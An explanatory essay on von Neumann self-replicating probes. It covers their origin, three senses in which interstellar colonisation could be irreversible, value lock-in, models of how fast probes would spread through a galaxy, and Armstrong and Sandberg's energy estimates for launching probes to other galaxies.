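# Von Neumann probes and the irreversibility of interstellar colonisation

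## What is a von Neumann probe, and what would make its spread irreversible?

A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that can build working copies of itself from material at its destination. It would travel to another star, mine an asteroid or a moon, build new probes and launch them towards further stars to do the same. Launching one probe could in principle be enough for a civilisation to settle a whole galaxy. Nobody has built one. The idea interests people who think about the very long run because later generations might be unable to undo a launch, and because it might determine whose values prevail across most of the reachable universe.

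The home civilisation is the one that launches the first probes. A colony is any star system that probes or their products have settled, whether or not living people are there.

### A machine that copies itself

The name comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked whether a machine could make another machine exactly like itself. There seems to be a catch. A machine that builds from a plan would need a plan of itself, and if the plan is one of its parts, then the plan must include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, escaped the regress by using the plan in two different ways. His imagined machine sits in a reservoir where elementary parts float in large numbers (about a dozen kinds would do, he thought), and it has three components:

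- a constructor, A, which builds whatever object its instructions describe;
- a copier, B, which duplicates any set of instructions, much as a machine might punch a second tape identical to the first;
- a controller, C, which runs the other two in the right order.

Let D stand for A, B and C together. An engineer writes instructions I(D) that describe only D, and inserts them into D. The result, E = D + I(D), can reproduce. The controller first has A follow I(D) to build a second D. It then has B copy I(D) and puts the copy inside the second D, which becomes a second E. Last, it releases the new machine. No regress arises, because D is complete before the engineer adds I(D), and I(D) does not have to describe itself for B to copy it.

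Von Neumann also considered instructions that describe D plus some further object, F. A machine with those instructions makes a copy of itself and an F in every generation. He noted that random changes to the instructions are usually lethal, but if a change affects only the F part, the machine still reproduces and makes a different object alongside its copy. In a probe, F might be mines, telescopes or cities, or the software that holds a colony's goals. An error in the goals would then not stop the copying. The scheme therefore allows value drift from the beginning, meaning change in the goals of a colony or its machines that nobody at home intended.

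The fuller theory appeared posthumously in von Neumann (1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed. One of his models replaces the reservoir with a flat grid of cells. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, describes the machine in this model as having a body of 80 by 400 cells and a tail of coded instructions 150,000 cells long, nearly five times the size of the body.

### From messenger to coloniser

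Von Neumann seems never to have connected any of this with space travel. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that he did, and they would prefer the term "self-replicating probes". The idea of the spacecraft came from Ronald Bracewell, a radio scientist at Stanford. In *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, Bracewell (1960) asked how an advanced society might contact neighbours 100 light-years away (a light-year is the distance light travels in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres). He assumed about a thousand likely stars within that range. Sending a modest probe to each star seemed better to him than running a thousand powerful transmitters for many years on the chance that somebody was listening, which he found implausible. Each probe would orbit its star at a temperate distance, draw power from the starlight and monitor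 the radio bands. If it picked up a signal, it would repeat it back, and the senders would notice an echo with a strange delay. Once they repeated the echo in turn, a conversation could begin.

In Bracewell's scheme, a factory at home builds every probe and none copies itself, so the factory must build ten times as many probes to reach ten thousand stars as to reach a thousand. According to Freitas and Merkle, Michael Arbib was apparently the first scientist to suggest, in 1974, that the probes should reproduce as they travelled outwards. In the same passage he asked what would happen if they started to mutate.

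Robert Freitas then made the first engineering study of a self-replicating probe. He began with Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for an uncrewed ship that would fly past Barnard's star, and enlarged it so that it could stop at its destination. He added a package named SEED to the payload, which would land on a moon of a giant planet and grow into an automated factory that built one new starship every 500 years. Von Neumann's machine takes ready-made parts from the reservoir, but a probe has to mine and refine rock, ice and gas before it can build anything. Freitas pointed out that it must therefore carry far more descriptive data than any replicating machine that existed when he wrote. He said the design was meant to show that such a probe was plausible and was not a set of blueprints.

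Later writers have kept the principle but changed the spacecraft. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) distinguish the replicator, the self-copying payload, from the probe, which also includes rockets and other equipment. They want the replicator to be a universal constructor, a machine that can make many things, including other universal constructors that need not be identical to it. They remark that a ship carrying human couples, a large database and a factory would qualify, although it would be a poor design. The definition also allows later generations to differ from the first on purpose as well as by accident.

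### Distance and delay

Astronomers and engineers give very high speeds as fractions of *c*, the speed of light, which is about 300,000 kilometres per second. A probe at 0.5*c* takes two years to cross one light-year. Neither matter nor messages can travel faster than *c*, so anyone who sends a question to a colony *d* light-years away must wait at least 2*d* years for an answer. That is 20 years for a star ten light-years away and 100,000 years for one 50,000 light-years away across the Milky Way. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light-years away. The physicist Jay Olson, in *Capturing the cosmos*, puts the wait for even a snapshot from there at five million years or more, because the probe must travel out and the picture must travel back.

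The space between distant galaxies is expanding, so cosmologists use comoving distance. They measure it on a grid that expands with the universe, and galaxies stay at nearly fixed positions on that grid. Comoving distance equals ordinary distance today, so a galaxy at a comoving distance of ten billion light-years is that far away now but will be much farther away when a probe arrives.

### Three meanings of "irreversible"

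People who call the launch irreversible may mean that nobody can recall the probes. Olson makes this point when he warns that "it's no good changing your mind after the launch". He imagines a world that forbids cosmic expansion for a thousand years, then briefly lets the ban lapse and launches one probe. He argues that the outcome for the cosmos is the same as if the ban had never existed. Within a galaxy, however, a recall order sent by radio can reach a probe in flight, because the signal travels faster than the probe. Whether the probe turns round depends on whether its builders gave it a receiver and designed it to respond.

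Irreversibility can also mean that nobody can govern the colonies. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, gives the example of an aggressor that conquers an occupied galaxy. Colonies in neighbouring galaxies might need millions of years to learn of the attack and prepare a response, and each would have good reason to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others. Courts and police work on Earth because they act soon after the offence. Forethought's proposed remedy is an artificial enforcer aboard every probe, which would govern the colony from within because distance rules out governing it from outside.

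In the last sense, irreversibility means that nobody can later change how space is divided among owners and their values. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses this possibility in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If star systems are defence-dominant, meaning that they are much easier to hold than to take, the first distribution could last indefinitely. Owners might trade some systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first. A finders-keepers rule would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest.

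Each of these claims could be true without the others. MacAskill mentions small craft that would build an array of radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. If such a craft had no receiver in flight, nobody could recall it, but the colony it founded could still take orders from home, including an order to hand the system to someone else. Government from home could fail alone if probes responded to recall until they landed, but the colonists then ignored home and fought endless wars over one another's stars. The division of the stars alone could be permanent if an auction before launch assigned every star system to an owner and machines enforced the assignment for ever. The home civilisation could then still turn back a probe in flight and legislate for its colonies on everything except who owns what.

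### Value lock-in and persistent path-dependence

A fixed division of space matters mostly because owners have values and act on them. The standard term for the fixing of values is value lock-in, and MacAskill considers the best available definition to be the one in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means machines that can do the intellectual work people do.) *AGI and Lock-in* defines value lock-in as an event that reduces uncertainty about which values powerful actors will hold. Before the event, they might end up with any of many different values. After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and any of them is very unlikely ever to adopt values from outside that set.

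Value lock-in still permits a lot of change. Suppose that a hundred value systems are in contention before a launch, and that afterwards every colony holds one of three, with almost no chance that any will adopt one of the other ninety-seven. Value lock-in has then occurred, even if nobody knows how the three will divide the stars, and even if the colonies' laws, arts and sciences keep changing for as long as the colonies last.

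MacAskill accepts the definition but dislikes the word "lock-in", because it suggests a state with no way out. He thinks this leaves out some of the most important cases, in which the people in power could change their society but never do. Defining lock-in as persistence does not help much. Too loose a test includes states that nobody would call locked in, while too strict a test excludes a society that swings forever between boom and bust within narrow limits. He also sees no sharp line between a "significant" fall in uncertainty and a smaller one. He therefore uses the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect has this property if it could easily have failed to happen, if it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future, and if it changes how good we should expect that future to be.

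A society that cannot change and one that chooses not to may look alike from outside, even after a million years. In one colony, machines enforce a founding constitution and block every amendment, whatever the inhabitants want. In another, an immortal ruling group has full power to rewrite the law but is content with it. Forecasting the first colony's future is an engineering problem of whether the enforcement works and keeps working, while forecasting the second's means guessing at the rulers' motives. An argument, perhaps in a signal from home, might still persuade those rulers to change the law.

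The word "any" makes the definition hard to satisfy. Armstrong and Sandberg count about 250 billion stars in the Milky Way. If each became a colony with a one-in-a-billion chance of ever departing from its founders' values, about 250 would do so. Forethought likewise calls it a statistical inevitability that some settlements will go badly wrong. How much this weakens the case for lock-in depends on how far a deviant colony can spread. If stars are easy to defend, its neighbours would struggle to correct it, but it would also struggle to take their stars and may remain a local exception.

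MacAskill thinks stability on this scale is possible even though almost nothing in past politics or morals has lasted. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in a slot. Past rulers died, could not determine what their successors would value, and could not build institutions that reliably pursued their aims afterwards. He thinks technology could remove each of these limits, but he is not confident that it will. The analogy does not show that societies will settle, because a roulette wheel is designed to stop and nobody knows whether societies tend towards stability.

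### The argument for lock-in by expansion

Different writers supply different parts of the case that interstellar expansion would fix values for good. Assembled, it runs as follows.

1. Cheap launch: a civilisation, or a group within it, can send out self-copying probes for a small share of its resources.
2. Fast spread: the probes and their descendants settle a vast region in a time that is short by astronomical standards.
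3. Loss of control: because of distance and the limit of light speed, the home civilisation can no longer recall, overtake or govern what it has sent.
4. Faithful copying: each colony keeps the values it was sent with and passes them on unchanged.
5. Secure possession: whoever settles a star system first can hold it against all comers.
6. Therefore, lock-in: soon after the first launches, the range of values that powerful actors will ever hold shrinks sharply and is very unlikely to widen again.

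Launch, spread and loss of control would be enough to make expansion irreversible for the people at home, but would not settle which values the colonies end up with. If copying is inaccurate, the colonies' values diverge, and the home civilisation loses its influence without anyone having locked in a set of values. If copying is accurate but colonies cannot securely hold their territory, those best at conquest may end up with most of the stars. That might also narrow the range of values, though to a set that the launchers never chose.

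Faithful copying is hard to reconcile with a complete loss of control. A builder who can make values survive thousands of rounds of copying can presumably make rules survive too, so the home civilisation keeps some influence after launch. The generation that writes the instructions has an enormous amount of that influence, and its descendants have little or none.

Lock-in also does not require any loss of control. A home civilisation that could still command every colony, and never changed its mind, would produce the same narrow range of values. MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes how this might happen on Earth before any probe leaves, if a dominant power wrote a constitution and had it enforced by AI systems designed to preserve it. By Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, the founding of that regime would then be the decisive event, because it would remove the uncertainty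 before the probes carried the result outwards.

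## How would self-copying probes spread through a galaxy?

The argument for lock-in by expansion holds only if the probes spread fast. How fast they spread through a galaxy depends mostly on how long each generation takes to produce the next and how far the new copies fly.

### One cycle of copying

Freitas's 1980 design includes figures for a full copying cycle, which Armstrong and Sandberg still used in 2013. Freitas's ship weighs 10.7 million tons at departure, including 10.1 million tons of helium-3 and deuterium for its fusion engines. It accelerates for four years to 12 per cent of the speed of light, coasts for 43 years to Barnard's star and takes about four more years to stop. The replicator, SEED, weighs 443 tons, and its miners, refineries and assembly robots take 500 years to grow it into a factory of 346,000 tons on a moon about 100 kilometres across. The factory then spends another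 500 years digging up some 60 billion tons of the moon to make one new ship, while balloon-borne plants extract the fuel from the atmosphere of the nearby giant planet.

With only the machines it landed with, SEED would need 390,000 years to make a ship. If it builds the factory first, the first copy leaves about 1,000 years after arrival, and later copies follow every 500 years until the factory wears out. Freitas thought a factory might last 5,000 years and launch nine ships. Armstrong and Sandberg simplify this to a 500-ton replicator with a replication time (the time from a probe's arrival to the launch of its own copies) of 500 years. They take 500 tons as an upper limit on the size of a workable replicator.

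Freitas assumed the 500 years and then solved for the size of factory needed to meet it. This implies that SEED grows by 1.3 per cent a year, which he thought modest for automated industry. At 10 per cent a year, the same growth would take 67 years. His list of materials is also rough. For the parts of the factory that no engineer had designed, he used the materials that the United States consumed each year from 1972 to 1976, leaving out items such as sand and the carbon black in car tyres. His figures are useful as a worked example, but they do not predict how long a real probe would take.

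### The speed of the front

Suppose that each colony sends its copies a distance *d*, that the copies cruise at speed *v*, and that a new colony has replication time *T*. One generation then lasts *d*/*v* + *T* years, and in that time the settled region grows outwards by *d*. The colonisation front, which is the outer surface of the settled region, moves at speed

*u* = *d* / (*d*/*v* + *T*).

If probes travel ten light-years between stars at 0.1*c*, each trip takes 100 years. If they then need 500 years to copy themselves, a generation lasts 600 years and the front advances at 10/600 of the speed of light, or about 0.017*c*. At that speed, it crosses the 100,000 light-years of the Milky Way in about six million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age of about ten billion years.

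The probes spend one million of those six million years in flight and the other five million building, at 10,000 stops of 500 years each. In general, probes crossing a galaxy of width *L* at speed *v* spend *L*/*v* years in flight and make *L*/*d* stops of *T* years each, where *d* is the distance between stops. The table shows the effect of changing one quantity at a time.

| Change from the example | Years per generation | Front speed | Years to cross 100,000 light-years |
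|---|---|---|---|
| None (*d* = 10 light-years, *v* = 0.1*c*, *T* = 500 years) | 600 | 0.017*c* | 6.0 million |
| *v* = 0.5*c* | 520 | 0.019*c* | 5.2 million |
| *v* = 0.01*c* | 1,500 | 0.0067*c* | 15 million |
| *T* = 1,000 years | 1,100 | 0.0091*c* | 11 million |
| *T* = 50 years | 150 | 0.067*c* | 1.5 million |
| *d* = 100 light-years | 1,500 | 0.067*c* | 1.5 million |
| *d* = 1,000 light-years | 10,500 | 0.095*c* | 1.05 million |

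A fivefold increase in cruise speed saves less than a million years, because the probes spend most of their time building. Faster copying or longer hops save 4.5 million years. The row for *T* = 1,000 years uses Freitas's delay before the first copy and gives 11 million years, close to his estimate of about ten million for exploring the galaxy.

Real stars are unevenly spaced. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, derive the same formula for even spacing and then let each probe fly to a star at a random distance within its range. Many hops are then shorter than ten light-years, but each still requires 500 years of building. Their average gives a front speed of 0.013*c* for the example above, and a crossing time of 7.7 million years. Irregular spacing therefore slows the crossing somewhat but does not change its order of magnitude.

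### Why doubling gives way to a bubble

Self-copying probes would spread exponentially at first. If every colony founds one new colony per generation, there are 2 to the power *g* colonies after *g* generations. After 38 generations there would be 275 billion, enough for every star in the Milky Way. At 600 years per generation, that would take 22,800 years.

This cannot happen, because even light travels only 22,800 light-years in that time. The front in the example would be 380 light-years from home, and the region inside it holds fewer than a million stars. The number of colonies can keep doubling only while enough vacant stars are within reach.

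The density of stars determines how soon the probes run out of new ones. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, assume that a tenth of star systems are habitable. Their figure for the density of habitable systems implies about 0.004 stars of all kinds per cubic light-year in the galactic disc. After *g* generations the front is 10*g* light-years from home, and the sphere inside it has a volume of (4π/3)(10*g*)³ cubic light-years and contains about 17*g*³ stars. After ten generations, doubling has produced 1,024 colonies among some 17,000 stars. After 16 generations, the front is about 160 light-years out, and there are 65,536 colonies among roughly 69,000 stars. One more doubling would require more stars than the sphere contains.

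Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues give a lower stellar density near the Sun, 0.0023 stars per cubic light-year. At that density, the probes would outnumber the available stars after 15 generations instead of 17. Even a large error in the density has little effect on this number of generations, because the number of probes doubles with each one.

From then on, the number of colonies depends on the volume of the bubble. The radius grows in proportion to time, so the volume grows with the cube of time. Colonies deep inside have only settled neighbours, so expansion continues only at the surface. The number of colonies doubles each generation during the doubling phase, but rises by only about 20 per cent at the 16th generation and 6 per cent at the 50th. By then the bubble is about 1,000 light-years across, roughly the thickness of the galactic disc. It can then spread only along the disc, so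 the number of colonies grows with the square of time.

Once the bubble has formed, building more copies barely speeds up the front. If each colony launched ten probes per generation instead of one, still to nearby stars, the colonies would use up the vacant stars within reach after two or three generations. Crossing the galaxy would still take about six million years.

The doubling phase matters because it produces enough probes to keep the whole front moving. Valdes and Freitas compared one self-copying probe, which took 100 years to build, with a home factory that built an ordinary single-use probe every ten years. The home factory was ahead for about the first thousand stars, out to about 100 light-years. Beyond a million stars, or about 1,000 light-years, self-copying probes also beat ordinary probes that went on from star to star. Small fleets that cannot copy themselves do far worse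 over a whole galaxy. In *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes* (2009), Cotta and Morales simulated eight such probes and found that they needed about three billion years to explore a quarter of the galaxy.

### What the published models assume

Published estimates of how long probes would take to fill the galaxy range from under a million years to more than the galaxy's age. Much of the disagreement comes from whether each modeller assumes the slow step is the flight, the wait between launches, or the search for a usable star within range.

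The physicist Frank Tipler made the best-known case for fast spread in 1980. According to *More Recent Developments*, a survey of work on self-reproducing machines since the 1960s, he argued that any species engaged in interstellar communication would eventually develop a self-replicating universal constructor. He called the resulting spacecraft "von Neumann probes" and used the idea to argue that no other intelligent species exists. Later authors report his timescale very differently. Bjørk (2007), in *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes*, gives four million to 300 million years, depending on the speed of the probes. Cotta and Morales give about 300 million and call even that overoptimistic, while Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues attribute a crossing time of 650,000 years to both Tipler and the astrophysicist Michael Hart. "Tipler's estimate" is hard to interpret without the probe speed,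 because crossing 100,000 light-years in 650,000 years requires the front to average 0.15*c*, while crossing in 300 million years requires only 0.0003*c*, or 100 kilometres per second.

In 1981, William Newman and Carl Sagan calculated a much slower spread by assuming a longer wait between launches. They treated colonisation as diffusion, in which settlers wander outwards and multiply where they settle. In the simplest models of this kind, the speed of the settlement front is proportional to the square root of the population growth rate, so cutting growth to a hundredth slows the front to a tenth of its speed. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues recount that Newman and Sagan assumed that only well-populated worlds would send out ships and that long-lived civilisations would have low population growth. The time to fill the Milky Way could then approach or exceed the galaxy's age. The economist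 Robin Hanson notes in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that Newman and Sagan were even willing to assume zero growth.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues repeat two objections to this model. Population pressure is a doubtful motive for interstellar settlement, because sending people to the stars can hardly relieve crowding at home. And the restraint can keep the galaxy empty only if every settlement maintains it permanently. A third objection matters more for von Neumann probes. A probe is programmed to copy itself and does not have to wait for a world to fill with people. Newman and Sagan's slow front may describe people seeking new worlds, but it does not apply to machines that start building on arrival. In their 1983 reply to Tipler, Sagan and Newman argued instead that such machines would be so dangerous and hard to control that nobody would build them.

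In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, Nicholson and Forgan (2013) simulated probes in a box of up to 200,000 stars. Under their own power, the probes reach only 0.00003*c*, about the speed of the Voyager spacecraft. Each probe gathers interstellar gas, builds one replica in flight and releases it on arrival, so copying adds no travel time.

In some runs the probes used gravity assists, or slingshots. A probe that swings past a star leaves at the same speed relative to the star but in a new direction. Because the star is moving around the galaxy, the probe can gain speed relative to the galaxy, and repeated slingshots accelerated some probes to around 0.01*c*. Without slingshots, a single probe needed about ten billion years to visit every star in the box, while self-copying probes needed five to ten million years. With slingshots, copying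 cut the time from 100 million years to about one million.

Nicholson and Forgan extrapolated roughly to the whole galaxy and got 100 million years for powered flight and ten million with slingshots. The powered figure is too low for the Milky Way, because a probe travelling at 0.00003*c* would need more than three billion years to fly 100,000 light-years, even without stopping. The slingshot figure is possible only if the probes travel close to their top speed for nearly the whole journey. The simulated box is also about twelve times as crowded as the Sun's neighbourhood, which makes the hops too short. A probe on a slingshot course never stops, so this is a model of exploration. To found a colony, a probe would have to slow down and lose the speed it had gained.

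### Gaps, and stars that move

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues model a galaxy in which usable stars may be hard to find. They call this the Aurora effect, after Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which a world that looks habitable proves impossible to settle. In the model, only a fraction *f* of systems can be settled, and each probe has a maximum range.

If the stars stood still, a shortage of usable systems could stop the expansion, because colonies would fill an isolated cluster and find nothing else within range. The team placed points at random in a box and found that nearly all of them join into one network when the average distance to the fourth-nearest usable system is within the probe's range. With a range of ten light-years and the local density of stars, about 38 per cent of systems must be usable.

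For machines, such gaps should be easy to cross. Freitas's design needs a giant planet with a suitable moon. If only one star in five has such a planet, a network with a range of ten light-years would break into pieces, but a range of 12.4 light-years would reconnect it. An interstellar ship that can fly ten light-years can probably be made to fly two or three more. A replicator that needed only a little starlight and any asteroid would seldom encounter such gaps.

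Stars also drift relative to one another, typically at about 30 kilometres per second near the Sun, with the fastest reaching around 100. A colony that has no usable star in range can wait until one passes, while its own star carries it into new regions. The team calculates that the fastest stars alone would spread settlement across 100,000 light-years in about 300 million years. This is an upper limit on the time needed, because it does not depend on the speed or range of the probes or on the share of usable stars. It also applies to Nicholson and Forgan's powered probes, which fly at only a third of the stars' typical drift speed.

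The ceiling assumes that colonies last. If they can die, which Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues define as losing the ability to launch probes, some usable systems may be empty long after the front has passed. Let *L*<sub>t</sub> be the average time between a colony's launches and *S* the average life of a colony. In a steady state, the settled share of usable systems is 1 − *L*<sub>t</sub>/*S*, since each colony must found one successor on average before it dies. A colony that launches every 500 years and lasts 5,000, as Freitas hoped his factory might, would leave about a tenth of systems empty at any time. Where colonies die faster than they can normally find new targets, the formula predicts an empty galaxy, but the team's simulations still produced surviving clusters whose colonies kept resettling one another, with large empty regions between the clusters.

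If old colonies keep dying, somebody with different values can take their stars without a fight, so reaching a system first doesn't secure it permanently. The first division of the galaxy can be locked in only if colonies repair themselves indefinitely or their neighbours always reach the empty systems first.

### Short hops or high fan-out

In the models above, probes mostly travel to nearby stars. A colony could instead send many probes directly to distant ones. If each colony sends out *k* new probes, a number called its fan-out, the *g*-th generation contains *k* to the power *g* colonies. Three generations are enough to reach the Milky Way's 250 billion stars if each colony sends out about 6,300 probes, and two are enough if each sends out 500,000.

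Freitas's own machinery could produce enough probes for every star in the galaxy in three generations. He calculated that if SEED grew for 1,000 years instead of 500, its factory would build three ships every two years. After 1,500 years of growth, the factory would use up the moon in 33 years. A moon of that size holds enough material for about 40,000 ships, and 40,000 cubed is 64 trillion, over 250 times the number of stars. Each colony would take three times as long to start launching as in the 500-year example, but probes on the way to the far side of the galaxy would stop only twice, so replication would add little to the total time. At 0.1*c*, with each leg pointing roughly outwards, the crossing would take about one million years instead of six million.

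Probes need a way to avoid travelling to the same stars. In Nicholson and Forgan's simulation, each probe claimed the nearest free star and every other probe knew of the claim instantly, although real signals can't travel faster than light. Distant probes sometimes claimed a star before nearer ones were available, and in powered flight the last 1 per cent of stars added about 40 per cent to the total time. Valdes and Freitas avoid competing claims by dividing the territory in advance. Each offspring of the first probe receives its own region and divides it among its own offspring, until every region contains a single star.

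Armstrong and Sandberg propose "a far higher fan-out than is usual", with probes sent to other galaxies as well as to stars. They argue that a payload able to lie inert between stars could probably do so on a much longer flight. The launch site would have to supply the energy for a great many fast probes at once.

Losses in flight limit how far a colony can send its probes. Hanson's model uses essentially the same front-speed formula, but adds a delay for stopping and lets each colony choose how far to send its probes. Longer hops mean fewer stops but expose each probe to more dust, radiation and mechanical failure. The front can advance only if, on average, at least one probe from each colony's launches survives. If half the remaining probes failed every 1,000 light-years, a colony that launched 40,000 could expect about one to reach 15,000 light-years, too few to settle a whole region there.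 High fan-out therefore requires durable probes or many spares. Hanson also expects competition among colonies to favour whatever combination of hop length and speed moves the front fastest.

The two patterns differ in how likely colonies are to keep the home civilisation's goals. With ten-light-year hops from one edge of the galaxy, the farthest colony is 10,000 generations from home. If each act of copying has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of altering a colony's goals, the farthest colony has about a 37 per cent chance of inheriting them unaltered. A colony three generations from home has a 99.97 per cent chance, although the remaining 0.03 per cent would still be 75 million colonies.

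The number of generations also affects control. With short hops, the home civilisation builds one probe or a handful, and later factories that it never inspects build almost all the rest. With high fan-out, it could build and test the entire first generation itself, leaving only two further rounds of copying that it could not supervise. Short hops, however, make it easier for a home government to change its plans. The front stops to build 10,000 times, and a radio message from home travels 60 times as fast as the front, so new orders can reach the colonies before they build the next generation, if they listen. A three-generation expansion has only two such stops after the first launch, so its founders have to decide far more in advance.

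## Could such probes be built and launched, and at what cost?

The argument for lock-in by expansion assumes that launching probes takes few resources. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg consider an extreme case, in which one civilisation sends probes to every galaxy it can reach, and estimate that the launches would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output. The estimate relies on their designs for a replicator, a way to slow it down on arrival, a power supply and a launcher, and some of these designs are much more convincing than others.

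### Reasoning about machines nobody can build yet

Armstrong and Sandberg use what the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler calls exploratory engineering, which looks for designs that known physics allows and that people could plausibly build one day. They admit that the second condition is much harder to check than the first, so they add two assumptions. One is that people will eventually be able to do, under their own control, anything that happens in nature. Since cells copy themselves and brains think, self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence should be possible within a few thousand years, perhaps by reprogramming cells. The other is that people can automate any task they can perform, so the size of a job is no obstacle given enough time, energy and equipment.

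Living things are only partial evidence that such a probe could be built. Cells copy themselves in water full of nutrients, but no known organism grows on a bare asteroid, let alone builds a spacecraft there. The first assumption covers each ability separately and leaves open whether one small machine can combine them.

### A replicator of 30 grams or 500 tons

Every extra gram of replicator requires more fuel, so Armstrong and Sandberg look for the lightest one that seems plausible, well below the 500 tons of Freitas's design. Living replicators can be far lighter. An *E. coli* bacterium weighs 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ kg, and the smallest acorns weigh a gram. They point out that an acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making acorns. Information adds little weight, since DNA can store about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram. By the estimate they cite, three grams could hold all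 the data in the world. They settle on 30 grams, including the computer and the manipulator arms, and imagine something that moves over an asteroid like a centipede and extracts minerals as roots do.

An acorn, however, grows in soil, air and water and makes only oaks, whereas the replicator would have to refine rock in a vacuum and build computers, reactors and launchers. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) criticises imagining a replicator as a kind of bacterium that copies itself "somehow, almost magically", and describes a collection of different robots that can replicate only as a group. Such a collection might still grow from a small seed, as Freitas's payload was meant to grow into a factory nearly 800 times its weight, but nobody knows how small the seed can be. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate the cost for both limits, which differ by a factor of 17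 million.

### The mass of the brakes

The launcher stays at home, but the probe has to carry whatever it needs to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that it brakes with rockets alone. The relativistic rocket equation relates the change in speed, Δ*v*, to the mass before braking, *m*₀, and the mass left afterwards, *m*₁:

Δ*v* = *c* tanh[(*I*/*c*) ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)]

Here *I* is the effective exhaust speed, given by *I*/*c* = √(2η − η²), where η is the share of the fuel's mass that the engine turns into energy. Uranium fission turns about 0.09 per cent of the fuel's mass into energy. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the engine achieves 90 per cent of this and that fuel makes up 95 per cent of the rocket, which gives an exhaust speed of 0.0397*c*.

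Solving the equation for the mass ratio gives *m*₀/*m*₁ = exp[artanh(Δ*v*/*c*) ÷ (*I*/*c*)]. For a stop from 0.5*c*, the exponent is 0.549 ÷ 0.0397, or about 13.8, so the probe must weigh about a million times as much as the replicator. A 30-gram replicator therefore needs a probe of about 31 tons, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 35. Fusion, with an exhaust speed of 0.0843*c*, lets a 15-ton probe stop from 0.8*c*. Antimatter, at 0.567*c*, lets a 5 kg probe stop from 0.99*c*.

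A probe's mass rises exponentially with its speed, and a fusion probe that had to stop from 0.99*c* would weigh more than a billion tons. For the most distant galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg also consider a 1 kg probe with no main rocket, because the expansion of the universe would remove most of its speed before it arrived.

### Power from a dismantled planet

The energy for the launches would come from a Dyson swarm, many solar collectors orbiting a star and capturing much of its light. Armstrong and Sandberg propose building it with material from Mercury. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would provide 3.9 kg per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. That is more than enough for mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells.

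Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Machines use the power to mine rock and throw it into space, where other machines turn it into collectors that beam more power back. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting rock, at nine million joules per kilogram, and that half the rock is suitable for collectors. They allow five years to process each batch and put it in orbit. On these figures, each square kilometre of collectors lifts enough material in five years for about 670 more. Six rounds multiply the area by about 10¹⁷, which is more than the 4 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres needed for the full sphere, so the job takes about 30 years. Their model gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving Mercury in the last four years.

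They expect the details to matter little once the feedback is running, and they are right about processing time, since the same rough sum gives 250 years even at 50 years per round. Heat is a bigger problem. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If heat equal to just 1 per cent of that went into the ground during those last four years, the surface would have to reach about 2,100°C to radiate it away, and the rock would melt. The builders would need enormous radiators or a much slower schedule, perhaps centuries or longer. That delay would be trivial on a cosmic scale but would matter a great deal to a government that hoped to finish within one lifetime.

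### The six-hour sum

Armstrong and Sandberg suggest launching the probes with coilguns, which accelerate a projectile with a long row of electromagnets. A coilgun's theoretical efficiency is close to 100 per cent, but Armstrong and Sandberg assume 50 per cent.

1. A 15-ton probe at 0.8*c* has a kinetic energy of 8.99 × 10²⁰ joules.
2. Two probes for each of 762 million galaxies make 1.52 billion probes, with a total energy of 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules.
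3. At 50 per cent efficiency, the launchers draw 2.73 × 10³⁰ joules.
4. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the swarm delivers a third of that, or 1.27 × 10²⁶ watts.
5. Dividing the energy by the power gives about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

| Rocket | Launch mass | Speed | Energy per probe (joules) | Probes | Time with 30 g replicator | Time with 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
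| Fission | 35 tons | 0.5*c* | 4.87 × 10²⁰ | 231 million | 1,780 seconds | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tons | 0.8*c* | 8.99 × 10²⁰ | 1.52 billion | 21,600 seconds | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 0.99*c* | 2.74 × 10¹⁸ | 165 billion | 8,310 seconds | 4,390 years |
| None | 1 kg | 0.99*c* | 5.47 × 10¹⁷ | 165 billion | 1,430 seconds | 754 years |

The launch masses and energies in the table are for the 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg give the energy of the 1 kg probe as 5.47 × 10¹⁸ joules, but their total for all 165 billion probes is correct and implies 5.47 × 10¹⁷ joules per probe.

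With a 500-ton replicator, each probe becomes 17 million times heavier, and the launches would take between 754 and 11,400 years of the swarm's full output, counting only energy. Each fission probe would weigh about 580 million tons, and together they would need about 40,000 times as much uranium as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate Mercury contains. Heavy fission probes are therefore not feasible on this scale.

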